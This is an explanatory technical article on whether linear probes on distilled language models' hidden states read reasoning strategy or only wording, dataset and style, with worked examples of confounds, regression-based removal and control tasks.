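# Do hidden-state probes on distilled language models read reasoning strategy or only wording and style?

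## What is being read when a probe decodes a teacher's reasoning category from a student?

In distillation, a large language model, the teacher, writes out solutions to many problems, and engineers train a smaller model, the student, on those solutions. This can pass part of the teacher's ability to the student. The written-out working is called a reasoning trace. Distillation began as a way to copy a large network's predictions into a compact one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites work from 2023 for the step to written rationales.

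After distillation, students often solve more problems, and their output comes to resemble the teacher's. Output alone does not show whether a student has also adopted the teacher's way of solving problems. Researchers therefore use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the student's internal activity which kind of reasoning the teacher used. If the probe succeeds, something in that activity varies with the kind of reasoning, but it is hard to say what.

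### Training on traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. For distillation, engineers put a set of questions to the teacher, usually keep only the traces that pass a check such as a correct final answer, and adjust the student's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until it gives high probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. *HEAL* (2026) states the quantity to minimise. For a question $q$ and a trace with tokens $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

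$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_S(p_t \mid q, p_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student's probability for the teacher's next token, given the question and the trace up to that point. A second sum of the same form covers the tokens of the answer. No term in the formula refers to a strategy. A filler word such as "Wait" enters the sum in the same way as a token that carries a step of the argument, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's wording and the teacher's working at once.

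It is an open question how much of the benefit of distillation comes from wording. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) fine-tuned students on about 18,000 traces from R1, a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. Llama 3.2 3B, a small general-purpose model, rose from 36.4% to 68.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then had GPT-4o, a model without specialised reasoning training, write traces that imitated the stages and stock phrases of R1's ("Wait", "What if", "Let me double-check"). The same student reached 64.2% when trained on those traces, and 48.2% when trained on traces altered to end in a wrong answer. Lippmann and Yang do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, since the altered traces still contained correct working up to the answer. A student that scores better after distillation may therefore have learned mostly style, mostly method, or some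 of each.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model is a stack of layers. As it processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. Each hidden state depends on the model's weights and the text up to that token. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, worked with Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state.

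Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed reading such states with the simplest classifier available. They worked on image networks, but the method carries over unchanged. The experimenter freezes the network, collects hidden states with known labels, and fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad \operatorname{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

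Here $h$ is the hidden state. Each row of $W$ gives one category a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means choosing $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. This does not change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

A probe has to be scored on examples that were not used to fit it. A probe for two categories on Qwen3-14B has 10,242 parameters, so with only a few hundred training examples it can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. Hidden states from the same trace also closely resemble each other, so the same trace should not be used for both fitting and scoring. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) prevents this by dividing whole questions into five groups and scoring each group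 with a probe fitted on the other four.

That study also shows why plain accuracy can mislead. Its probe predicts whether a hidden state, transplanted into a run without written reasoning, recovers the right answer. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, 17% of states do on average, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. The study instead reports AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5.

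### Two strategies and a score of 95%

In an invented example, a teacher solves some problems by splitting them into cases and others by working backwards from the goal. Asked to show that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$, it may write "Case 1: $n$ is even" and "Case 2: $n$ is odd", and check each under its own heading. Or it may write "We want $n(n+1)$ to be even. For this it suffices that one factor is even", and then observe that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Its case-splitting traces come in short numbered blocks, while its backward traces are continuous prose full of "we want" and "it suffices".

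A student trains on several thousand of these traces. It then processes new traces by the same teacher, split evenly between the two kinds, and a probe on one of its middle layers classifies 95% of them correctly (this figure is also invented).

The reasoning category is the label "cases" or "backwards". The strategy is how the solution proceeds, whatever words express it. For example, "An even $n$ makes both terms even, an odd $n$ makes both odd, and either way the sum is even" splits into cases without headings. A surface cue is a feature of the text that correlates with the category but is not the strategy itself, such as the words "Case 1", the numbered blocks, the length, or the fact that most case-splitting problems came from one textbook. In the teacher's traces, the strategy and the cues nearly always occur together, so either could account for the 95%.

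The labels make strategy and wording harder to separate, since in most studies they come from the text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for instance, extracts the type of arithmetic operation from each written step. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 sort stretches of mathematical traces into eight operations, including recall, deduction and decomposition. They designed the categories to capture the function of a step rather than its wording alone, but GPT-5 had only the text to go by. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled stretches. If a labeller relies on words such as "Case 1", a probe fitted to its labels will rely on them too. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately reproduced a cruder practice that is common in the field, labelling each problem by the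 dataset it came from. Every "deductive" example was therefore also a LogiQA example, so the probe could have reached its 100% accuracy by detecting either the type of reasoning or the dataset.

Even if the labels were fixed beforehand, for example by instructing the teacher to work backwards, they would still be linked to the text, because the instruction reaches the student only through what the teacher writes. The student's hidden states are computed from that text, so they cannot add information about the category that the text lacked, though they can make the information easier to extract. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio illustrate by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of its raw bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion in time only from the photograph. Since the text already contained the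 category, the remaining question for a probe on the student is what form the category takes in the student's layers.

### Rival explanations

At least five accounts of the 95% are possible, and each calls for its own comparison.

| What the probe may rely on | How this would look in the example | Which control addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised examples | The probe has stored particular problems or words with their labels, and meets them again in the test set. | A control task, with random labels on the same inputs, measures how well the probe can score by memorising. |
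| Cue words | The hidden state carries "Case 1" or "it suffices". | A text-only baseline measures how well the words predict the category without the student. |
| Style, layout or dataset | The hidden state carries numbered blocks, or the flavour of one textbook. | Style-matched and style-swapped texts, drawn from the same problems, separate the category from its usual presentation. |
| A strategy that any competent reader of the text would represent | The hidden state marks case-splitting in any wording, and did so before the student saw the teacher's traces. | A pre-distillation network that scores as high as the student favours this account. |
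| A strategy acquired by distillation | The hidden state marks case-splitting in any wording, and did not do so before. | A gain over the pre-distillation network that survives a change of style favours this account. |

A further check is to probe a randomly initialised network with the student's architecture. Because its weights are untrained, anything a probe decodes from it does not come from learning by the network.

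Even if one deleted cue words such as "Case 1" and "it suffices" from every trace and fit the probe again, the remaining vocabulary might still reveal the category. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with emotions. He took stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, and represented each story by the average of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. Simple classifiers on these averages still identified each of twelve emotions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief share vocabulary even when the word "grief" is absent, and proofs by cases may well share vocabulary in the same way.

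The last two accounts in the table both hold that the student represents the strategy, but they differ greatly in how much of this they attribute to distillation. Jeong and colleagues could decode their operations from Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model older than R1, with an average AUROC of 0.958. A student may therefore be able to tell a deduction from a calculation before distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) attributes most of what distilled models write either to sentences learned directly from the teacher or to patterns already in the student that training strengthened. Fitting a probe only to the distilled student cannot show whether the representation it detects was there before distillation.

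### Decodable, represented, used

Discussions of probes often confuse three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the category is decodable, meaning that some classifier predicts it from held-out hidden states better than chance. The 95% result establishes only this claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not that a model uses it.

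The student represents the strategy if its hidden states track how a solution proceeds. They should then group a proof by cases with other proofs by cases, even when it is written in the flowing prose of the backward traces, and rewording it should not move it to another category. A probe can succeed even if the hidden states don't behave this way, because a weak signal can be enough for a classifier. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe could recover the speaker's identity from the top layers of a network tuned for speech recognition, although speaker identity contributed very little to reconstructing those layers from known features.

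Philosophers require more than successful decoding before they say that a system represents a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A student would misrepresent its reasoning category if its activations signalled "backwards" during a proof by cases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs. For work on distilled students, it is practical to treat use as a separate claim, because the controls in the table bear on representation but none of them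 tests whether the student uses the information.

A student uses information if its further output depends on that information. A probe can decode information even when the network has no use for it, as an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows. The researchers trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a network trained on an equal amount of mixed material. Much of the signal came from pretrained word vectors. In a companion comparison, replacing these with random starting values cut the probe's accuracy on the same architecture from 83.7% to 60.1%. A student in distillation also starts from earlier training, so a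 probe may decode a category that the student neither needed for the teacher's traces nor learned from them.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the gap to the procedure itself. The experimenter trains the network first and the probe afterwards, and the network's own task plays no part in the second step. Testing for use means intervening. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the experimenter removes from the hidden state $h$ its component along the probe's direction $w$,

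$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and lets the network continue from $\tilde{h}$. If the student had finished the even case and now failed to open the odd one, that would be evidence that it had been using the information, provided the removal did not damage something else. If it carried on as before, the matter would stay open, since the same information may survive elsewhere in the network.

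## How can a probe score perfectly without reading any reasoning?

Sahoo and colleagues labelled each problem by its dataset, so their probe could score perfectly just by recognising the dataset. They chose this design to warn about this problem, and the warning is sound. They also concluded that the hidden states hold no structure specific to reasoning. Their main test doesn't support this stronger claim, because it would have produced the same result whether or not such structure existed.

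### Three datasets for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues took 250 problems from each of three question sets. They used LogiQA 2.0, in which the solver works out what follows from a passage, to represent deduction. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, to represent induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. They used αNLI, in which the solver chooses which of two hypotheses accounts for two observations, to represent abduction, the search for the best explanation. LogiQA and ARC problems have four answer choices, while αNLI problems have two.

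The researchers gave Qwen3-14B every problem in the same prompt template. They turned off its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its working before its visible answer, and it got 86% of the problems right. They collected hidden states at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed the question but before it wrote any of its solution. A probe on these states can detect the type of problem, or perhaps how the model is about to proceed, but not reasoning in progress.

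A probe at each layer was scored on held-out problems using five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy started near chance and peaked at layer 32.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for category, layer 32 | 100% | 33.3% by chance |
| Probe for dataset, layer 32 | 100% | 33.3% by chance |
| Probe for category, four-option problems only | near 100% | 50% by chance |
| Category predicted from the number of options alone | 33.3% | 33.3% by chance |
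| Both probes after regressing out dataset, option count and response length | about 33.5% | 33.3% by chance |
| Written solutions that match the intended category | 42.5% | 33.3% by chance |
| Wrong answers corrected by steering | 40.0% | 31.7% for random directions |

The dataset probe had to score as well as the category probe, because "deduction" and "LogiQA" label the same 250 problems. The three question sets also differ in subject, vocabulary and length, which is enough to justify the warning.

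The probe's perfect score also suggests that it detected the dataset. The question sets match kinds of reasoning only loosely, and some ARC questions probably call for deduction. A probe that tracked reasoning should have classified those questions as deduction and lost points for it. Sahoo and colleagues make this argument themselves, and it is a good one, but it applies only to what this probe relied on. The hidden states could still carry information about reasoning that the probe did not need.

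### What regressing out the dataset removes

To show that format fully explained the probe's accuracy, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each of the 5,120 numbers in a hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the predictions and fitted new probes to what was left, the residual. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%. They concluded that "no reasoning-specific geometry remains".

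The regression receives one indicator variable per dataset. Its best prediction for a LogiQA state is therefore close to the average LogiQA state, and subtracting it moves that average to zero. The same happens to ARC and αNLI. Because each category consists of exactly one dataset, all three categories end up with the same average. An invented example with a single number per hidden state and two problems per category shows the effect:

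| Category and dataset | Before | Average | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (LogiQA) | 0 and 2 | 1 | −1 and +1 |
| Induction (ARC) | 5 and 7 | 6 | −1 and +1 |
| Abduction (αNLI) | 10 and 12 | 11 | −1 and +1 |

Cut-offs at 3.5 and 8.5 separate the categories perfectly before the subtraction, but the categories are identical afterwards. The calculation doesn't depend on why deduction problems sat near 1 and abduction problems near 11. The residuals would be −1 and +1 whether the gap came from LogiQA's long passages or from a model that had recognised a deduction and prepared for it.

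The other two variables make little difference. The dataset already determines the number of options. Response length varies within a dataset, so subtracting its effect removes slightly more, but the averages stay at zero. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates somewhat, so their averages would have been close to zero but not exactly zero.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves the general fact behind the example. When an experimenter fits a linear classifier with a convex loss, such as the usual loss for probes, the classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all categories have the same average hidden state. The direction that matters here takes one step. Write $\mu_y$ for the average state of category $y$ and $L$ for the loss. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the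 average (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Wh+b,\,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\mu_y+b,\,y)\big].$$

If every $\mu_y$ equals the same $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that outputs $W\mu+b$ for every input. The weights $W$ then can't improve on a constant prediction, whatever the dimension of the hidden state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe therefore scores at chance by construction on the data used to fit the eraser, so that score is no evidence about anything else.

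The same result could also support the opposite conclusion. Renaming the three indicator variables "deduction", "induction" and "abduction" does not change the regression, and the dataset probe still falls to 33.5%. A researcher could then report that the differences between datasets vanish once reasoning category is removed, and conclude that the probe had detected reasoning. The fall to chance therefore shows only that this design cannot separate format from reasoning.

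Sahoo and colleagues write in their limitations section that a regression on dataset identity can explain nearly all the variance and may remove "genuine signal alongside format information". They suggest a milder version that regresses out only option count and response length, but leave it to future work.

The milder version, which removes only option count, would at least have an outcome that is not fixed in advance. In the invented example, it subtracts 3.5, the joint average of the four-option problems, from both LogiQA and ARC. Deduction then sits at −3.5 and −1.5 and induction at 1.5 and 3.5, so a probe can still tell them apart. The real data would probably behave similarly, because the probe stayed near 100% among four-option problems, where option count is constant. This would show that something besides option count separates the two, but it would not identify what, since LogiQA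 would still be the only source of deduction.

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. If the abduction problems had been at 7 and 15 instead of 10 and 12, their average would still be 11, but their residuals would be −4 and +4. A nonlinear classifier could separate these from residuals of −1 and +1 by size, but a linear probe could not.

Sahoo and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions each category's cloud of states occupies. They found 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction, and attributed these differences to format as well. Their estimate depends only on distances between states within a category. Moving a whole cloud does not change those distances, so the regression on dataset would leave the three values almost unchanged. The datasets differ so much that they may well be the cause, but the residual analysis does not test this.

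### The number of options and the first layers

Sahoo and colleagues report that the number of options alone predicts the category with 33.3% accuracy, which is chance, although their heading says it "partially separates" the categories. A classifier that answered "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would get all 250 αNLI problems and all 250 LogiQA problems right, which is 500 of 750, or 66.7%. A feature with the same value for every problem would give 33.3%, so there may be a mistake in how the variable entered the classifier, but the paper doesn't explain the result. If this is a mistake, it makes option count look like a weaker predictor than it is. It has little effect on the main argument, because the comparison among four-option problems already shows that the probe could use other differences.

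The probe's accuracy is near chance in the first layers because it takes its hidden state from the last token of the prompt, and every prompt ends in the same words, "Your reasoning and answer:". Before the first layer, the hidden state at that position represents only the token itself, so it is identical for all 750 problems. No classifier can separate identical inputs, so with three balanced categories the probe scores 33.3%. The rise to 100% in later layers therefore need not mean that the model is gradually working out what kind of reasoning a problem needs.

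Each layer then uses attention to copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the last position comes to reflect the passage, the question and the options. The rise in accuracy therefore shows at least that information about the prompt has reached the last token. That information could be as simple as the presence of science vocabulary. If the states had been averaged over the whole prompt instead of taken from the last token, a probe could have used that vocabulary before the first layer.

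If an experimenter probes a distilled student at a fixed closing phrase, accuracy will be low in early layers and high in middle layers for almost any property of the text, including its layout. A peak in accuracy at one layer therefore doesn't show that the student represents strategy there.

### Written solutions and steering

Besides the regression, Sahoo and colleagues tested whether the model's written solutions differ by category. They wrote a short description of each kind of reasoning, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion, and ran the descriptions and solutions through Qwen3-14B. They then assigned each solution to the description with the most similar last-layer hidden states. The assigned category matched the intended one in 42.5% of cases, which they take as a sign that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

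According to the paper's description of its method, agreement significantly above 33.3% would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. By that criterion, the observed 42.5% suggests that the model does adapt. If all 750 solutions were counted, the standard error at chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above 33.3%. The effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

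The 42.5% result is also not good evidence for adaptation, because the same confound applies. The description of abduction mentions hypotheses and competing explanations, and a solution to an αNLI problem is likely to contain those words whatever its method. Similarity between hidden states can reflect shared vocabulary, so 42.5% may overstate the differences in reasoning. It may also understate them, because a general description is a crude standard for comparing whole solutions.

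The last test was steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference between the average states of two categories, scaled it, and added it at layer 32 on problems that the model had previously answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of the answers. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 20 random directions of the same size, which corrected nearly as many, 31.7% on average. Without this control, the 40.0% would have looked like a success.

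The test does not establish that the direction has no effect, because it is small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate one. It used at most 15 problems. If it used all 15, the targeted direction's 40.0% is six corrected answers, against an average of 4.75 for the random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well as the targeted one, since $(5+1)/(20+1) \approx 0.286$. Even if the targeted direction had beaten every random one, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048.

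Another limitation is that the steering direction runs from one dataset's average to another's, so it mixes everything that distinguishes the datasets. If only a small part of that difference concerned reasoning, adding the whole vector would mostly push the model towards a different subject or layout. The number of correct answers could also change without any change in the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues did measure how often steering changed the kind of reasoning, and report similar rates for targeted and random directions, but this measure has the same problems of sample size and mixed direction. The steering result is compatible with the view that the separation reflects format, but adds little support for it.

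A positive steering result would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also used one dataset for each kind of reasoning: JustLogic for deduction, DEER for induction and ART for abduction. Within each dataset, they used a probe to contrast hidden states from a prompt that led to a correct answer with those from a weaker prompt that led to a wrong one. The probe gave them a vector, and adding the deduction vector to Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on deduction from 48.95% to 55.22%.

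Within each of these probes, the dataset does not predict the label, which is an improvement on the Qwen3 design. The confound reappears when Wang and Lei compare the three vectors, because the vectors also come from different datasets. They find that the vectors are almost perpendicular and infer that models represent the three kinds of reasoning separately. However, two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional hidden-state space would also be nearly perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically around 1/64.

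The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raise a further doubt because all three vectors helped by a similar amount, increasing accuracy from 76.26% to between 77.75% and 78.31%. This is roughly what we would expect if each vector carried something general about successful answers.

### When removing a nuisance feature is informative

Regressing out a nuisance feature can be a useful test if the feature varies within each category. In the invented distillation example, suppose the case-splitting and backward traces now each come from two textbooks, A and B, and each hidden state is a single number. Case-splitting traces lie at 0 for textbook A and 4 for textbook B, and backward traces lie at 2 and 6. The average is 1 for textbook A and 5 for textbook B. Subtracting these averages removes the difference between textbooks and leaves all case-splitting traces at −1 and all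 backward traces at +1, so a probe still separates them perfectly.

If the kind of trace had made no difference within a textbook, both kinds would be at 0 in A and at 4 in B, and every residual would be zero. A fall to chance would then mean that the probe had nothing to use beyond the textbook. The outcome here depends on the hidden states, whereas in the Qwen3 experiment the design determined it.

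Real collections of traces usually fall between these extremes. Say that 900 of 1,000 case-splitting traces come from textbook A, but only 300 of 1,000 backward traces do. He and colleagues give the AUROC that one can reach from such a nuisance feature alone. With $\beta$ for the difference between the two proportions, it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.9 - 0.3}{2} = 0.8.$$

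A probe that scores clearly above 0.8 must use something besides the textbook. One that scores 0.8 or less may also use something else, so He and colleagues recommend a second score computed only on pairs of examples that share the nuisance value (here, the textbook). In this example, 340,000 of the million possible pairs of one case-splitting trace and one backward trace come from the same textbook. The data from LogiQA, ARC and αNLI contain no such pairs, because all problems in a dataset belong to the same category. Counting these pairs takes a minute and is worth doing before any regression.

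When category and nuisance partly overlap, removing every linear trace of the nuisance also removes some of the category. A study by He and colleagues shows this on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the nuisance is a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat that condition. Erasing information about the tube with the method from *LEACE* made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A modified version, which removes only the differences between patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, recovered most of the lost performance. It requires both kinds of patients in each diagnostic group. The equivalent for reasoning traces is a collection with examples of every category from every dataset, but the experiment on Qwen3 includes only three of the nine combinations.

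Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found the same drawback in a different technique. Null-space projection trains a probe for the nuisance, removes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats. Across four datasets, it destroyed more of the task's own features as the correlation between task and nuisance grew, until the task classifier did no better than chance. This happens partly because the nuisance probe also puts weight on task features. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can do so even when the nuisance's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

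A more careful eraser does not solve the problem when the overlap is complete. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) looks for a projection $P$ that removes the covariance of the hidden states with the nuisance $z$ and keeps their covariance with the task label $y$:

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}.$$

If the category $y$ and the dataset $z$ are the same variable, then $\Sigma_{hz} = \Sigma_{hy}$, and the two conditions can both hold only if $\Sigma_{hy}$ was already zero. So no $P$ can discard the dataset and keep the category.

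Neuroscientists met these problems earlier, when they began to train classifiers on brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, distinguish true signal, which relates to the target but not to the confound, from confounded signal, which relates to both. They predicted people's gender from brain structure, with brain size as the confound. Gender and brain size correlate at about 0.63, so roughly 60% of the variance in gender ($1 - 0.63^2$) is unrelated to brain size and could show up as true signal. In the Qwen3 experiment, none of the variance in reasoning category is unrelated to dataset.

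Snoek and colleagues also describe a case in which the regression was informative. Researchers had decoded from brain activity which of two rules a person was following, then noticed that people responded faster under one rule. Reaction times vary from trial to trial under both rules, so regressing them out could have left some of the signal in place. In many parts of the brain it left none, which is good evidence that the classifier there had picked up reaction time, though the correction was only linear.

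Snoek and colleagues found that accuracy can drop below chance when the experimenter regresses out the confound on all the data before cross-validating. The residuals of −1 and +1 from the first invented example show why. Holding out deduction's +1 leaves −1 as the only deduction state for training, while the other categories still average zero. A classifier that picks the nearest average will therefore assign the held-out state to another category. It makes the same mistake for every other state, so its accuracy is 0%, where chance is 33%.

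Refitting the regression inside each fold, on the training data only, removes this bias. It would not have helped with Qwen3, because dataset determines category within every fold too. Another method, discarding examples until the confound balances, inflated accuracy in simulations by Snoek and colleagues because the discarded examples tended to be hard to classify.

Even a well-designed regression removes only what a linear model can predict. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) show in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* that classifiers can still learn about a confound from what remains, which produces false positives. They propose leaving the inputs unchanged and adjusting the classifier's predictions afterwards, by dividing its performance into a part that the confound explains and a part that is independent of it. For a student trained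 on traces from several textbooks, this would mean measuring how much the probe's output improves a prediction of the category from the textbook alone. If the textbook already predicts the category perfectly, no improvement is possible, and the only remedy is to collect traces in which the textbook doesn't determine the category.

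## What do control tasks and selectivity rule out?

Even if the textbook doesn't determine the category, a probe can still score well by memorising. If the word "suffices" occurs in both training and test traces, a probe with enough parameters can store a category for it, whether or not the student's hidden states are organised by category. A control task measures how well a probe can score by memorising. The experimenter keeps the hidden states, replaces the categories with random labels, and trains the same kind of probe.

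### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and applied it to parts of speech. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which each word carries one of 45 tags such as "noun" or "adjective". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "run" might be labeled an adjective everywhere. They drew the tags at their real frequencies to keep the mix of labels about the same.

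ELMo can't have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. A probe can therefore beat chance only by recognising each word in the hidden state and memorising its label. For words that don't occur in the training text, it has to guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

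Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with at least one layer of units between input and output.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
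| MLP with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP also learned most of the arbitrary tags, and the linear probe memorised many of them too. The MLP's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's representations already separated words by part of speech.

Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped, as did weight decay, which penalises large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help the MLP on this task, where selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech.

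On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on real labels. Hewitt and Liang accept that an experimenter might still prefer the MLP here, because the simpler probe may be unable to extract some of the grammatical information.

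Selectivity can suggest what a probe relies on. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this may explain its higher accuracy, rather than a better representation of grammar. For a distilled student, a layer from which a probe can predict the reasoning category but not random word labels would be more likely to hold something beyond vocabulary, though the probe could still be relying on layout.

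### What should receive the random label?

A reasoning category usually applies to a sentence or a whole trace rather than to a word, so the experimenter must decide which unit gets a fixed random label in the control task.

| Unit | Example | What a high control score means |
|---|---|---|
| Cue word | Every state at "suffices" gets the label "cases". | The probe can identify cue words and store a label for each. |
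| Problem | All states from the proof about $n^2+n$ get one label. | The probe can recognise a problem that it met in training. |
| Template | All traces written from one prompt format get one label. | The probe can recognise the format. |
| Position | Every state at the 40th token gets one label. | The probe can tell how far into the trace a state lies. |

A control task is informative only if the units that get random labels occur in both the training and the test data. Suppose each of 200 problems is randomly given one of two labels, and the experimenter splits the data by whole problems. The probe is then tested only on problems it wasn't trained on, so it scores about 50% on the control task however much it can memorise. Selectivity is then its accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points, which adds nothing to a comparison with chance. If states from the same problem are in both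 the training and the test data, the control task becomes useful, because a high control score reveals the leak.

As a control, *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives each four-option question a random answer letter. It reports selectivity above 25 percentage points at the hidden state from which the model decodes its answer, and under 10 at another position. It scores its main probes on held-out questions. If it scores the control probes the same way, and each question contributes one state per position, they can't predict the random letters better than chance. Selectivity would then be little more than the main probe's accuracy minus 25 percentage points. It would still show that the answer is easier to read at one position than at the other, but it wouldn't measure how much the probe memorises.

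Other studies shuffle the real labels instead of drawing new ones. An early example is *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tested whether models encode geography, including which countries share a border. It repeated the shuffle ten times and averaged the results. Repeating matters most when there are few items to label. Four cue words and two categories allow only 16 labellings, and two of those give every word the same label, which makes the task trivial.

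*Refit the Probe* (2026) tests whether position alone could explain a probe's score. It probes networks on symbolic tasks, such as tracking nested brackets, where each position in a sequence has its own label. The control shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves how common each label is at each position. On the bracket task, probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432 with shuffled labels, close to the 0.2423 expected from guessing by position alone. They scored 1.000 with the real labels, so position cannot explain that result.

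An experimenter can also remove the opportunity to memorise. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed for features such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. Their constructed stories covered eight types of scenario, and they always tested a probe on a type absent from its training data, so memorising the plot of one type would not have helped with another.

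Yu and colleagues also used shuffled labels as a control for steering. They derived a direction from the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels, then compared the effect of adding it with the effect of adding the real direction. This is a stricter test than a comparison with random directions, such as the 20 used on Qwen3-14B. Because they penalized large weights, a probe's weight vector is a weighted sum of training states. It therefore points in directions in which hidden states vary, even when the labels are meaningless, whereas a random vector mostly does not.

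### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas applied control tasks to their probe, which predicts whether a hidden state will recover the right answer when transplanted. States from earlier positions in a chain of thought recover the answer more often than states from later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance by estimating a state's position and predicting the success rate there.

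The origin control gives every state at a given position in the chain the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the state's position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves each position's exact success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled successes there, so a probe can do no better than predict that rate.

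| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

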